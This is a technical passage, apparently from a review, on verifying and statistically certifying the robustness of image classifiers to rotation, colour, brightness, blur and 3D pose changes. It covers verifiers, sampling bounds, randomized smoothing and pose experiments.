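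The limits converge quickly when there is only one parameter. If the output switches between safe and violating at four settings, and the verifier can resolve every query, at most four cells stay undecided in each round. After ten rounds of halving, each cell covers 1/1,024 of the range, so the gap between the limits is at most 0.4%. Each round examines at most eight new cells with two queries each, so ten rounds take at most 160 calls, or under three hours per image at about a minute per call.

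More parameters make this harder, because the boundary between violations and safe settings is then a curve or surface that crosses more cells as the cells shrink. Halving every side of a cell splits it into 2 cells for one parameter, 64 for six, and about 10^308 for noise on 1,024 pixels.

Whether a verifier can settle a cell also depends on whether it is complete or incomplete. A complete verifier always reaches an answer if given enough time, while an incomplete one may return "unknown" (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025, *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*). A complete verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the number of units that could switch on or off within the range. An incomplete verifier encloses each such unit's output between simple bounds, which is faster but less precise.

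Smaller cells help both kinds. For a ReLU unit whose weighted sum z runs from −1 to 1, the lowest straight line that stays above its output is (z + 1)/2. This line allows an output of 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. If splitting the range separates negative from positive values of z, the unit is exactly linear on each side and the error disappears.

### Colour and rotation as extra layers

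In 2019, Mohapatra and colleagues put similar layers in front of a network for several other transformations, in a tool called Semantify-NN. Hue, for example, is a colour's position on the colour wheel, which they number from 0 to 6. As the hue h increases, the red component stays at its maximum until 1, falls to its minimum at 2, stays there until 4, then rises back to its maximum at 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, ReLU units can reproduce this exactly:

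red = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5)

Similar formulas give green and blue, so the encoding itself adds no error. For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Semantify-NN proved an average hue range of 1.79, while a grid search found failures at 1.96. Enclosing the recoloured images in a pixel box had given a proven range of only 0.007.

Rotation is much harder to verify. At most angles, a pixel in the original image contributes nothing to a given pixel in the rotated one, but over a short range of angles its share can rise as high as 1. Straight-line bounds on such a spike are very loose, even over a range of 2 degrees. With a single pass of the verifier and no splitting, Semantify-NN could prove robustness to rotations of only 0.008 degrees on average for the same CIFAR-10 network. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that good results would require splitting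 the range of angles into about 40,000 pieces.

Dividing each half-degree interval of rotation into 100 pieces takes less computation when the pieces share most of the calculation. The program works out the range of each unit's input on every piece, merges these ranges, and then computes one set of enclosing lines for all the pieces. With this method, the proved rotation rose to 10.65 degrees. The grid search found failures at 30.81 degrees on average, so a wide range of angles was neither proved safe nor shown to fail. For a network that recognises road signs, the two figures were much closer, at 31.5 and 33.4 degrees.

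Some splitting is unavoidable with this type of verifier. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if one pass certifies a set of images, it also certifies every blend of them. An even blend of a handwritten 1 turned 45 degrees left and the same 1 turned 45 degrees right is a grey X. If a network labels the X as something other than a 1, one pass can't certify it for both rotations, even if the network classifies every rotated 1 correctly.

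### Tighter bounds on rotated pixels

Noémie Cohen and Mélanie Ducoffe from the runway study later worked on verifying rotations for networks that detect runways during landing. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) explains that Semantify-NN's bounds are loose because it encloses each operation separately, including the sine, the cosine and the interpolation, so the errors build up. DeepG, a 2019 method by Balunović and colleagues, instead treats everything from the angle to the final pixel value as one function and encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines.

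DeepG works out how far to lower a line fitted at sampled angles by using a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel value and the line can change. If that limit is L, then over an interval of angles of width w, the gap is at least its value at the midpoint minus Lw/2.

For example, if the gap is 0.02 at the midpoint of a stretch 0.1 radians wide, and L is 0.5, the smallest possible gap is 0.02 − 0.025 = −0.005, so the line has to be lowered by 0.005 to be safe. If the stretch is then split in two and the gaps at the midpoints of the halves are 0.015 and 0.024, the smallest possible gaps are 0.0025 and 0.0115. Both are positive, so the original line was already valid.

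Interpolation still limits how closely a line can fit a new pixel's value. Batten and colleagues point out that this value can change slope abruptly whenever the pixel's source point crosses into another square of the original pixel grid. A straight line can't follow these bends, so there is always a range of possible values between the lower and upper lines.

The verifier lets each pixel take any value in its band, independently of the others. This brings back some of the pixel dimensions that using a single rotation angle was meant to remove. A band 0.1 wide amounts to noise of ±0.05 around a moving centre. At that noise level, Marabou could prove only 235 of the 1,097 runway images safe. Splitting the range of angles makes the bands narrower.

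Cohen and colleagues call such splitting a very effective way to gain precision, but DeepG is too slow to do much of it because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel to fit each line. Their replacement, Super-DeepG, uses the fact that the best line below a set of sampled values must touch at least one of them. For each sample the line might touch, the other samples set a lowest and a highest possible slope, and the best slope is one of these two. A graphics card can calculate all the candidate lines at once.

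The new method is as precise as DeepG and up to 526 times as fast. It also certified networks on TinyImageNet that had no special training for geometric robustness. TinyImageNet is a collection of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes.

### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems, each of which consists of a network, a range of inputs and a requirement. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe several sets in which the inputs vary in a meaningful way:

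| Problem set | What varies | Input dimensions | Weights in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | position and heading of a taxiing aircraft, plus two numbers for the surroundings | 4 | 203,000 |
| cGAN | distance to a vehicle ahead, plus four numbers for the surroundings | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million |
| Dist Shift | how a handwritten digit is slanted | 792 | 342,000 to 855,000 |
| MetaRoom | one movement of an indoor camera | 5,376 | 466,000 to 7.4 million |

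LinearizeNN and cGAN keep the number of dimensions low by placing a generative model in front of the network under test. The guarantee therefore applies only to images that the generative model can produce. Dist Shift also uses a generative model, and its 792 dimensions probably include the 784 pixels of the original digit, which stay fixed.

MetaRoom varies only one number but converts it into a lower and an upper bound for each pixel value, so the verifier has to handle a pixel box of 5,376 dimensions. The camera movements are tiny, for example 0.00025 degrees either way. Covering rotations of up to 10 degrees either way with cells of that size would take 40,000 cells per image.

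The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in about two months using the AI coding assistant Claude Code. The largest image classifier in the competition was VGG-16, with 138 million weights. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 pixel values vary.

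The tools can't necessarily verify other networks with as many weights, because the proposers of a problem set choose its networks and ranges, and often modify the networks to make them easier to verify. The two vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, for example, have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and their accuracy is about 60%. Even convolutional networks trained to make proofs easier can be difficult to verify. On one such CIFAR-10 network, with noise of up to 2/255 per pixel value, α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for 14% of the test images.

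## Guarantees from randomly sampled transformations

Random sampling needs only a network's outputs, so it works for large networks and transformers that verification programs can't handle. Counting the violations among randomly drawn settings can show, with a stated confidence, that the violation fraction V is below some limit, but it can't prove that no setting fails.

Suppose n independent draws contain no violation. If the true fraction were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when

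p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 draws contain no violations, V is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence, because a network with a larger V would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a sample. The same reasoning, known as the Clopper-Pearson method, also covers samples that contain violations. Five violations in 10,000 draws give an upper limit of 0.105%.

The number of draws needed grows slowly with the confidence level, because the 3 in the formula is the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 and rises only to 6.9 for 99.9% confidence. Higher confidence matters when there are many images, because at 95% confidence each, as many as 25 of 500 certificates could be wrong on average. For 95% confidence that all 500 hold, each can have at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong. With 10,000 clean draws per image, the limit is then 0.09%.

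The limit applies only to the distribution from which the transformations were drawn. Suppose the draws were uniform, but small changes are more common in practice, with a density that falls linearly from a peak in the middle of the range to zero at both ends. This density is at most twice the uniform one, so V under it is at most 0.06%. With six parameters, each distributed this way, the density can be 2^6 = 64 times the uniform one, and the limit rises to 1.9%.

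### The largest region a sample can miss

If every setting in a cube fails, the cube can take up at most a fraction V of the range. A cube that spans a fraction s of each side of a d-dimensional range takes up s^d of it. After 10,000 draws with no failures, V is 0.0003, so s can be at most the d-th root of 0.0003.

| Parameters | Example | Largest failing cube, as a share of each side | Clean draws needed to limit it to 1% |
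|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rotation | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 | rotation and two shifts | 6.7% | 3 million |
| 6 | position and orientation of a camera | 26% | 3 × 10^12 |
| 3,072 | pixel box of a CIFAR-10 image | 99.7% | 3 × 10^6,144 |

For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, 0.03% of the range is 0.018 degrees. If shifts of up to 3 pixels either way vary too, the sample could miss a block of failures that spans 4 degrees of rotation and 0.4 pixels of shift in each direction. In the pixel box, it could miss a cube that covers almost the whole range of every pixel value. The limit on V is 0.03% in all these cases, but missed failures can span more of each parameter's range as the number of parameters grows.

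The limit on cubes doesn't apply to thin shapes. With three parameters, the network could fail at every shift whenever the angle falls within one interval of 0.018 degrees. The limit also doesn't apply to scattered failures, since 3,000 separate intervals, each a ten-millionth of the range, also add up to 0.03%. Scattered failures are realistic because failing and safe angles often alternated in the plots by Engstrom and colleagues.

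A limit on how fast the output can change, like the one GeoRobust assumes, would rule out such narrow failures. Suppose the margin by which the correct class wins changes by at most L per degree. If the network fails by a margin m at some angle, it must also fail at every angle within m/L degrees. Except near the ends of the range, 10,000 random draws without a failure would therefore rule out any failure by more than 0.009L. Ordinary networks rarely have a known L small enough to make this result useful.

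### Stopping once the answer is clear

A fixed sample size wastes draws, because a few are enough to expose a network that fails at half of all settings. But stopping whenever the count looks good invalidates the confidence level. Fifty-nine draws without a violation show with 95% confidence that V is below 5%. Someone who restarts after each violation and stops at the first run of 59 draws without one will eventually certify a network with a V of 10%, or of 50%.

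An adaptive test avoids this with a margin of error that holds at every sample size at once. One such margin comes from an adaptive form of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of violations never differs from V by more than

√((0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8)/n)

whatever the number of draws n. The tester can look after every batch. If the observed share plus the margin is below the tolerated fraction, the image passes; if the share minus the margin is above it, the image fails; otherwise sampling continues.

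The test needs more draws when V is closer to the tolerated fraction. With a tolerated fraction of 5% and 99.99% confidence, it needs about 420 draws to reject an image with a V of 20%, if the observed share matches V. It needs about 3,800 to accept an image with no violations, 6,000 if V is 1%, and 98,000 if V is 4%.

When the network almost never fails on an image, the test based on Hoeffding's inequality uses far more samples than necessary. A fixed sample of 180 draws with no failures would support the same conclusion, because a network that failed on 5% of transformations would pass all 180 with probability 0.95^180, just under 0.01%. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the variation of a network that fails half the time, but the number of failures varies much less when failures are rare. A test based on exact binomial probabilities would avoid most of the extra sampling.

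### Using how far the output moves

Counting flips among randomly drawn transformations takes at least 10,000 draws to bring the upper limit on the fraction that flip the output down to 0.01%, even at modest confidence. In *CC-Cert*, Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) tried to certify far smaller fractions from 6,000 draws by recording how much each transformation changes the network's class probabilities.

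Let d be half the gap between the two highest probabilities for the original image, and let Z be the largest change in any class's probability after the transformation. If Z is less than d, the predicted class can't change, because the leader loses less than half of the gap and no rival gains as much as half. The violation fraction is therefore at most the probability that Z reaches d. For any t > 0, the Chernoff-Cramér method gives

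V ≤ P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td)

where E is the average over random settings. If Z is usually far below d, a large t makes the right-hand side tiny.

The true average is unknown, so Pautov and colleagues estimate it. They draw 200 transformations, calculate the bound for 500 values of t and keep the smallest. They repeat this 30 times, take the largest of the 30 results and divide it by 0.9 as a safety margin. Their theorem says that the final figure falls below the true bound with probability less than

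(1 / (1 + n(1 − 0.9)²/C²))^30

where n is 200 and C is the coefficient of variation of exp(tZ), its standard deviation divided by its mean. If C is about 1, as the theorem assumes, this is (1/3)^30, or about 5 × 10^−15.

The guarantee depends mostly on that assumption. Consider a network whose output is identical at all settings except one in 10,000, where it changes completely. The 6,000 draws miss those settings 55% of the time. Every measured Z is then zero, and with t as high as 10,000, which the procedure allows, the calculated bound is practically zero too. The procedure therefore certifies a fraction below 10^−10, although V is 10^−4. The theorem still holds, because C is about 100 in this example and the formula then limits the chance of error only to 99.4%. But a tester who has seen only zeros can't know that C is about 100. The proof also treats t as fixed in advance, whereas the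 procedure picks t after measuring the sample.

Real networks usually change their output gradually as an image turns or brightens, which makes the assumption more reasonable. The experiments used 500 test images from MNIST and 500 from CIFAR-10. The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. The grid column shows the share of images that the network classified correctly at every point of a coarse grid. The other two columns show the shares with certificates that V is below 10^−4 and 10^−10.

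| Transformation | Grid | V below 10^−4 | V below 10^−10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, up to 10 degrees | 73.4% | 71.0% | 64.6% |
| Brightness, up to 40% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 47.8% |
| Contrast, up to 40% | 91.6% | 69.6% | 62.4% |
| Translation, up to 20% | 40.4% | 35.2% | 28.0% |
| Scaling, up to 30% | 57.0% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| Rotation and brightness | 22.6% | 21.8% | 16.2% |

For most of these transformations, nearly every image that passes the grid also gets a certificate for a tiny V. A strict limit on the fraction of transformations that flip the output is therefore close to a worst-case requirement. This is not true of pixel changes, where a CIFAR-10 network can withstand over 90% of random noise but almost no attacks. Training on transformed images also increases the number of certificates. On MNIST, with rotations of up to 50 degrees, 16.4% of images got certificates at 10^−4 with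 an ordinary network, compared with 97.6% with one trained on transformed images.

The gap for contrast probably comes from the condition on Z, which penalises every large change, including favourable ones. If the top two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, then d is 0.15. A contrast change that raises the top probability to 0.8 gives a Z of at least 0.2 and counts against the image, even though the predicted class stays the same and its probability rises.

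For scaling combined with brightness, more images are certified than pass the grid test on the ordinary networks, with 10.4% against 10.2% on CIFAR-10 and 13.4% against 13.0% on MNIST. If both percentages cover the same 500 images, at least one certified image on CIFAR-10 and two on MNIST fail at a grid point. Those certificates are probably wrong, because a failing region with a probability below 10^−10 is very unlikely to contain one of a few thousand fixed points. Without the assumption about C, 6,000 draws with no failures support an upper limit of 0.05% on the failure probability, at 95% confidence.

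### Sampling inside a verification toolbox

Sampling has since become an option in tools built for exact proofs. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolbox that calculates all the outputs a set of inputs can produce. For networks too large for this, the toolbox offers a probabilistic mode based on conformal inference, which makes predictions about a new draw from the ranking of earlier ones. The computing time this mode needs depends on how long the network takes to run, not on its design, so it also suits networks that aren't piecewise-linear. Tumlin and colleagues use it on large networks that mark regions in lung X-rays.

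If exactly one of 10,000 independent draws is a violation, it is equally likely to fall in any position, so the chance that it comes last is 1 in 10,000. The chance that 9,999 draws are all clean and the next one fails is therefore at most 0.01%. This figure is an average over all the samples one might have drawn, whereas the 0.03% limit from the binomial count holds at a given confidence level, so the lower figure is not necessarily a stricter guarantee.

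The toolbox describes a set of inputs as a starting image plus multiples of some fixed directions, with linear limits on the multiples. A brightness range fits this description, but a range of rotations doesn't, because the rotated images follow a curve. Sampling only requires drawing an angle and rotating the image.

### From a probability to a worst-case guarantee

Unlike these methods, *TSS* protects against someone who chooses the transformation. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed one, which returns the original network's most common answer over many random transformations of the image. Engstrom and colleagues tested a similar vote for rotations and shifts. Failures that are scattered or limited to a narrow range of transformations have little effect on the vote.

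For brightness, let the random shifts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that the original network returns the winning class, and p_B an upper bound for any other class. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every brightness shift smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1. If p_B is simply 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

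To see why, suppose an adversary brightens the image by a before the classifier receives it. The smoothing adds a random shift b, so the network receives the original image shifted by a + b. The network outputs "dog" at the same total shifts as before, but the total shift is now centred on a instead of 0. "Dog" loses the most probability if its shifts are exactly those below some cut-off. That cut-off must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A), because these shifts had probability p_A before the adversary's change. Their probability is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − a/σ), which is more than one half as long as a is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

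For ImageNet, *TSS* certifies brightness shifts of up to 0.4 with a σ of 0.4. This requires Φ⁻¹(p_A) to exceed 1, so the original network must return the winning class on more than 84.1% of the random shifts. The smoothed classifier then returns that class at every shift in the range, even though the original network may return a different class for shifts with a total probability of almost 16%.

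Because p_A is unknown, *TSS* estimates it from 100,000 draws, with a 0.1% chance of error per image. Even if all the draws agree, the lower bound on p_A is only 99.993%, so R is at most 3.81σ. Larger ranges therefore need broader noise. Certifying shifts of up to 100 pixels with a σ of 20 pixels would require an R of 5σ, and *TSS* reports a certified accuracy of 0.0% for that setting. It reports 50.0% with a σ of 30 pixels and 55.4% with 40.

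The choice of parameter matters a great deal, even though the formula for R doesn't contain the number of dimensions. If an ImageNet classifier were smoothed instead with independent noise on every pixel value, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same 100,000 draws could prove stability within a Euclidean distance of at most 1.9. A brightness shift of b changes each of the 150,528 pixel values by b, which amounts to a distance of 388b, so the guarantee would cover shifts of up to 0.005.

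### Which transformations compose

The argument works only if two transformations in a row equal a single one with different parameters. *TSS* calls such transformations resolvable. Brightness shifts add up, and so do whole-pixel translations if translation fills the gap at the edge with a mirror image, because filling it with black would permanently lose part of the picture.

Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours under a bell-shaped weighting, adds up too if one measures it by the square of its radius. It can't be negative, so *TSS* smooths with exponential noise, which is never negative either. Blurring the image by α beforehand pushes all the noise above α, where its density rises by a factor of exp(α/m), with m the mean of the noise. The weight of the wrong answers can grow by at most this factor, so the vote is safe if

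(1 − p_A) × exp(α/m) < 1/2

For a squared radius of up to 36 and a mean of 10, p_A has to exceed 98.6%.

Contrast and brightness together are resolvable but don't simply add up. *TSS* writes the new image as e^k(x + b). Applying k₁ and b₁ and then k₂ and b₂ gives a total contrast of k₁ + k₂, but a total shift of b₁ + b₂e^(−k₁), because the second shift comes after the first change in contrast. The condition for a safe vote becomes

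√((k/σ)² + (be^k/τ)²) < ½ × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ and τ are the standard deviations of the contrast and brightness noise, and p_A and p_B include a correction for the rescaled noise. After a slight tightening of this condition, checking two corners is enough to certify a whole rectangle of settings.

These formulas ignore clipping. With clipping, the composition fails because reversing a brightness shift doesn't restore a pixel that was clipped to 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover overexposed photographs.

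Rotation and scaling interpolate between pixels, which blurs the image. Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice blurs it twice, so the result differs from a single 30-degree rotation. *TSS* therefore smooths the classifier with pixel noise instead of random angles. It rotates the image to a list of closely spaced angles, 556 in one CIFAR-10 setting, and at each angle the radius formula gives a Euclidean distance within which the smoothed classifier's prediction can't change. If every rotated image lies within the smallest of these distances from one on the list, the guarantee covers the whole range of angles.

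The remaining step is to bound the largest distance between a rotated image and the nearest one on the list. *TSS* measures this distance at many intermediate angles, 200 per gap in the same setting. Like DeepG, it uses a proved limit on the rate of change to cover the angles in between. These measurements need only the image, so the network has to process only the images at the listed angles. *TSS* stops sampling at an angle as soon as the proved radius is large enough.

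### Certified accuracy and its price

The table shows results for ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of 500 test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee for the whole range. The last column shows the accuracy of an ordinary network under the strongest attack tried in *TSS*. That network has 74.4% accuracy on clean images.

| Transformation | Smoothed, clean | Smoothed, certified | Ordinary, attacked |
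|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% each | 72.2% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation, up to 100 pixels | 73.0% | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, up to 30 degrees | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, up to 30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

The guarantee barely reduces accuracy for brightness. For rotation and scaling, the pixel noise needed to cover the gaps between angles or sizes lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points even before any attack. The smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack is 37.8% for rotation, almost the same as the ordinary network's, and for scaling it is lower, at 36.4%. Certified accuracy for rotation is 30.4% when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but it falls to 20.0% at 1 and 9.8% at 0.25.

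Smaller images are easier to certify. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees is 63.6%, while an ordinary network has 21.4% accuracy under attack. DeepG certified 10.6%, though on different networks.

The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the original network. Every prediction also takes many runs of the network, which led Pautov and colleagues to certify ordinary networks instead. *TSS* took an average of 45 seconds to certify one ImageNet image for brightness and 39 minutes for rotation.

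### The drop from 74.4% to 21.8%

To introduce the problem, *TSS* reports that an adversary who randomly changes brightness by up to 40% cuts an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. The paper's detailed results instead list 19.6% for random changes and 21.8% for a search that improves each random starting point step by step.

Both figures count an image as correct only if the network labels it correctly in all 100 random draws, so neither is an average over brightness settings. With ten draws per image, accuracy is 31.6%. Accuracy at a single random brightness must be at least that high. If the images that the network gets wrong before any brightness change stay wrong, it also can't exceed about 68%, because more than 31.6% of images would then be labeled correctly in all ten draws. The ten-draw result is therefore consistent with a mean violation fraction anywhere from 8%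 to 58%.

Accuracy also depends on how the adversary samples transformations. *TSS* tested a second sampling distribution that favours the ends of the range, on the assumption that extreme settings are more harmful. Ten draws from this distribution reduced accuracy to 22.8%, compared with 31.6% for ten uniform draws. After 100 draws, the two accuracies were nearly equal, at 18.4% and 19.6% respectively.

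## Three-dimensional pose, human recognition and the choice of range

Rotating a photograph can't show a side of the object that the camera missed, so in *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) placed 3D models of familiar objects in front of a virtual camera and rendered them in random poses. A pose has six parameters, three for the object's position (sideways, vertical and depth) and three for its angles. Yaw turns the object about a vertical axis, pitch tips its front up or down, and roll tilts it to one side.

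They bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept 30 that looked realistic and that Inception-v3, their main test network, recognised well. Twenty of the 30 are vehicles, and most of the rest are objects found near roads, such as a traffic light. For each object, they sampled a million poses under each of three lighting levels. They sampled all three rotation angles uniformly over the full circle, and depth uniformly from 0, near the camera, to −28, farthest away. The object's centre could lie anywhere in the frame.

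Inception-v3 gave the right label for a median of 3.09% of poses. It had scored 83.23% on ordinary views, in which each object stood upright at one of three distances and turned through 12 yaw angles. The paper's abstract reports that networks misclassify 97% of the pose space. With three million draws per object, the sampling error is about 0.01 percentage points, so any doubt about the figure comes from how the poses were chosen.

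The wrong answers varied widely. Across the 30 objects, the network used 990 of its 1,000 labels. Its confidence was usually lower when it was wrong (median 0.21) than when it was right (median 0.41), so a system that ignored low-confidence labels would avoid many of these errors.

### One parameter at a time

Alcorn and colleagues also took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and, for each pose, resampled one parameter 100 times while holding the other five fixed. Each failure rate below is therefore a violation fraction along a line through a correctly classified pose. The last column gives the median of the smallest changes that caused a failure.

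| Parameter | Failure rate | Smallest harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31 degrees |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02 degrees |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17 degrees |

The smallest changes that cause failures may be smaller than those the test found. If 100 random angles cover the full circle, the nearest one lies about 1.8 degrees from the starting angle on average, and the test misses any failure closer than the nearest sampled angle.

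The failure rates also give a hint about the shape of the region where the network succeeds. If that region were a single box in six dimensions, its share of the range would be the product of the six success rates:

0.58 × 0.51 × 0.19 × 0.31 × 0.17 × 0.19 = 0.06%

The measured share is about 50 times as large. Medians don't multiply exactly, but a gap this wide suggests that the correct poses form many separate clusters. Some of these clusters are duplicates, because a full circle for all three angles includes every orientation twice. For example, turning an object by 180 degrees in yaw, pitch and roll together returns it to its original orientation.

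### Retraining on the failures

Alcorn and colleagues tested whether training could fix the problem by retraining AlexNet, an older classifier, on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified renders of each of 30 objects. On new random poses of those objects, the retrained network's error rate was 6.7%, compared with 99.67% for the original. On seven other objects from the same classes, its error rate was 89.2%, compared with 99.81% for the original.

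Even the 6.7% may not reflect much understanding of shape. The added images all had a plain grey background and 30 classes of their own. As Alcorn and colleagues point out, the network could use the background to recognise an added image, and then needed only some colour or texture to tell the 30 objects apart. A low violation fraction for one 3D model of a school bus is therefore weak evidence about another.

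### Taking the 97% apart

The 97% is a median over objects that differ widely. The violation fraction is 50.1% for the umbrella and 99.7% for the jeep, and the mean over all 30 objects is 93%.

Some of the failures are confusions between similar classes, such as calling a minivan a minibus. Eight objects had under 1% of their poses classified correctly, and all eight are vehicles with similar classes among the 1,000, such as the minivan, the minibus and the beach wagon. But coarser labels don't remove the problem. Alcorn and colleagues tested YOLOv3, an object detector with a single "car" class, on poses of 13 objects that Inception-v3 had misclassified. YOLOv3 recognised the police van as a car in only 4% of its misclassified poses, and the beach wagon in 17%. Over all 13 objects, it was right on 24.5% of the misclassified poses, compared with 81.0% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified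 correctly.

The depth range matters more. An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. The ordinary views used distances of 4, 6 and 8. An object that fills the frame at a distance of 4 takes up at most a seventh of the width at a depth of −28, or about 43 of the 299 pixels across Inception-v3's input. In half of the random poses, it takes up less than two sevenths. The correct answers clustered near the camera, so a shorter depth range would have given a lower violation fraction.

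Restricting the range of poses can lower the failure rate only by a limited amount. If the restricted range keeps a share q of the original one, accuracy inside it can be at most 1/q times the original accuracy, and it reaches that maximum only if every correct pose lies inside. Distances from 4 to 8 make up a seventh of the depth range, so the median accuracy there is at most 7 × 3.09%, or about 22%. At least 78% of poses in that range still fail for a typical object.

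Drawing yaw, pitch and roll uniformly doesn't give every orientation an equal chance, much as VeriVis's list of distinct pictures doesn't give every angle equal weight. Only pitch determines how steeply the object's nose points up or down. When pitch is drawn uniformly from the full 360 degrees, the nose is within 30 degrees of straight up or straight down for 120 of them, or a third of all samples.

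The natural alternative is the rotation-invariant weighting, under which the object's nose is equally likely to point in any direction. Under this weighting, the nose points within 30 degrees of straight up or straight down in 1 − cos 30° = 13.4% of poses. With uniform angles, it does so in a third of poses, about two and a half times as many.

Changing to the rotation-invariant weighting multiplies the weight of a pose with pitch p by

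(π/2) × |cos p|

which is never more than 1.57. The median accuracy could thus rise to 4.9% at most, and the headline figure would still be 95%. Combining this with the shorter depth range allows a median accuracy of up to 34%. Suppose the object's centre must also stay within the middle half of the frame in both directions. This keeps a quarter of the remaining positions, so the limit rises fourfold, passes 100% and rules nothing out. With six parameters, a few restrictions that each look modest can remove most of the original range. Halving all six ranges would leave one part in 64.

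These limits don't show how accurate the network is in the smaller ranges. A side experiment suggests that distance alone doesn't explain its errors. Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random sampling with five balls, which look much the same from every side, so mainly position and depth affected the picture. The error rate was 4% to 5% for three soccer balls and 47% to 48% for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, though many of the wrong labels for those two were reasonable, such as "golf ball". But a soccer ball has an unusually distinctive pattern, and a small jeep may be much harder to identify than a small soccer ball.

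### How often the poses occur

Neither weighting of the angles matches how often poses occur on a road, where nearly every bus is upright. Suppose 99 of every 100 poses are ordinary views, with their measured error rate of 16.8%, and the other one comes from the random sample. The overall failure rate is then 17.6%, so the strange poses add less than one percentage point. But an overturned bus is the kind of obstacle a driving system most needs to recognise. Separate failure rates for ordinary traffic and accidents would be more useful than a single average.

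Alcorn and colleagues showed that failures like these also occur in real photographs and video. They collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 misclassified, five per object, and rendered their 3D models in matching poses. When the photograph showed an unusual view, the network also misclassified 98.3% of the matching renders. They then filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles and found misclassified frames in those videos.

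These photographs answer the objection that the failures come from unrealistic graphics, but they can't be used to estimate how often the failures occur, because they were selected for being misclassified. A search of the roughly 1,300 ImageNet photographs in each of several classes found nothing resembling the failing poses. Such poses are probably rare in ordinary photography, which would also explain why the network never learned to recognize them.

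### Larger networks and a narrower range

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 newer networks on 17 objects. They picked objects that a ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90% of the time within 10 degrees of upright. They then turned each object about one axis at a time and kept its size fixed. The total of 27,540 images is consistent with one image every 2 degrees for each combination of object, axis and background.

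On average, the networks were 29.5 percentage points less accurate on all other poses than on these near-upright ones. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, lost 14.5 points and the worst lost 45.5. These losses are far smaller than the 80 points that Inception-v3 lost in the 2018 experiment. Larger training sets explain part of the difference. Noisy Student was trained on 300 million images, and the networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection of about a million did much worse.

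The narrower range explains another part. When Abbas and Deny rotated the objects about all three axes and also varied their size, the losses grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points, so the worst network came close to the 2018 result. For most networks, accuracy under both changes was roughly the accuracy under rotation alone multiplied by the accuracy under scaling alone. By this rule, a network that is right on 70% of rotated objects and 80% of rescaled ones should be right on about 56% of objects with both changes.

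In the version published in 2023, Abbas and Deny point out that under this rule each added kind of change adds its own errors. If six changes each left 90% accuracy, all six together would leave 53%. A network can therefore have a high violation fraction over a combined range even if it is fairly accurate when each parameter varies alone.

The background also affects the result. The weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright behind a rotated object, presumably because they were partly recognising the scene, while the best networks did better when the background turned with the object. Two tests with the same objects and angles can therefore rank networks differently, depending on the background.

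To get a mix of poses closer to everyday use, Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 images from videos that people had filmed while walking around common objects. Accuracy on these was 5.2 points lower on average than on a new set of ordinary photographs of the same categories. It had already fallen 10.4 points between the original ImageNet photographs and that new set. The people filming seldom captured an object from below or upside down, so the videos contain few of the poses that reduced accuracy most.

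### People and models on the same poses

A violation counts against a network only if the picture still shows enough to identify the object. A jeep seen from directly below could be almost any car. Abbas and Deny found that Noisy Student mistook a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark in poses that hid its head, as a person would. But Noisy Student also labelled a cannon as a harp, which a person probably wouldn't do.

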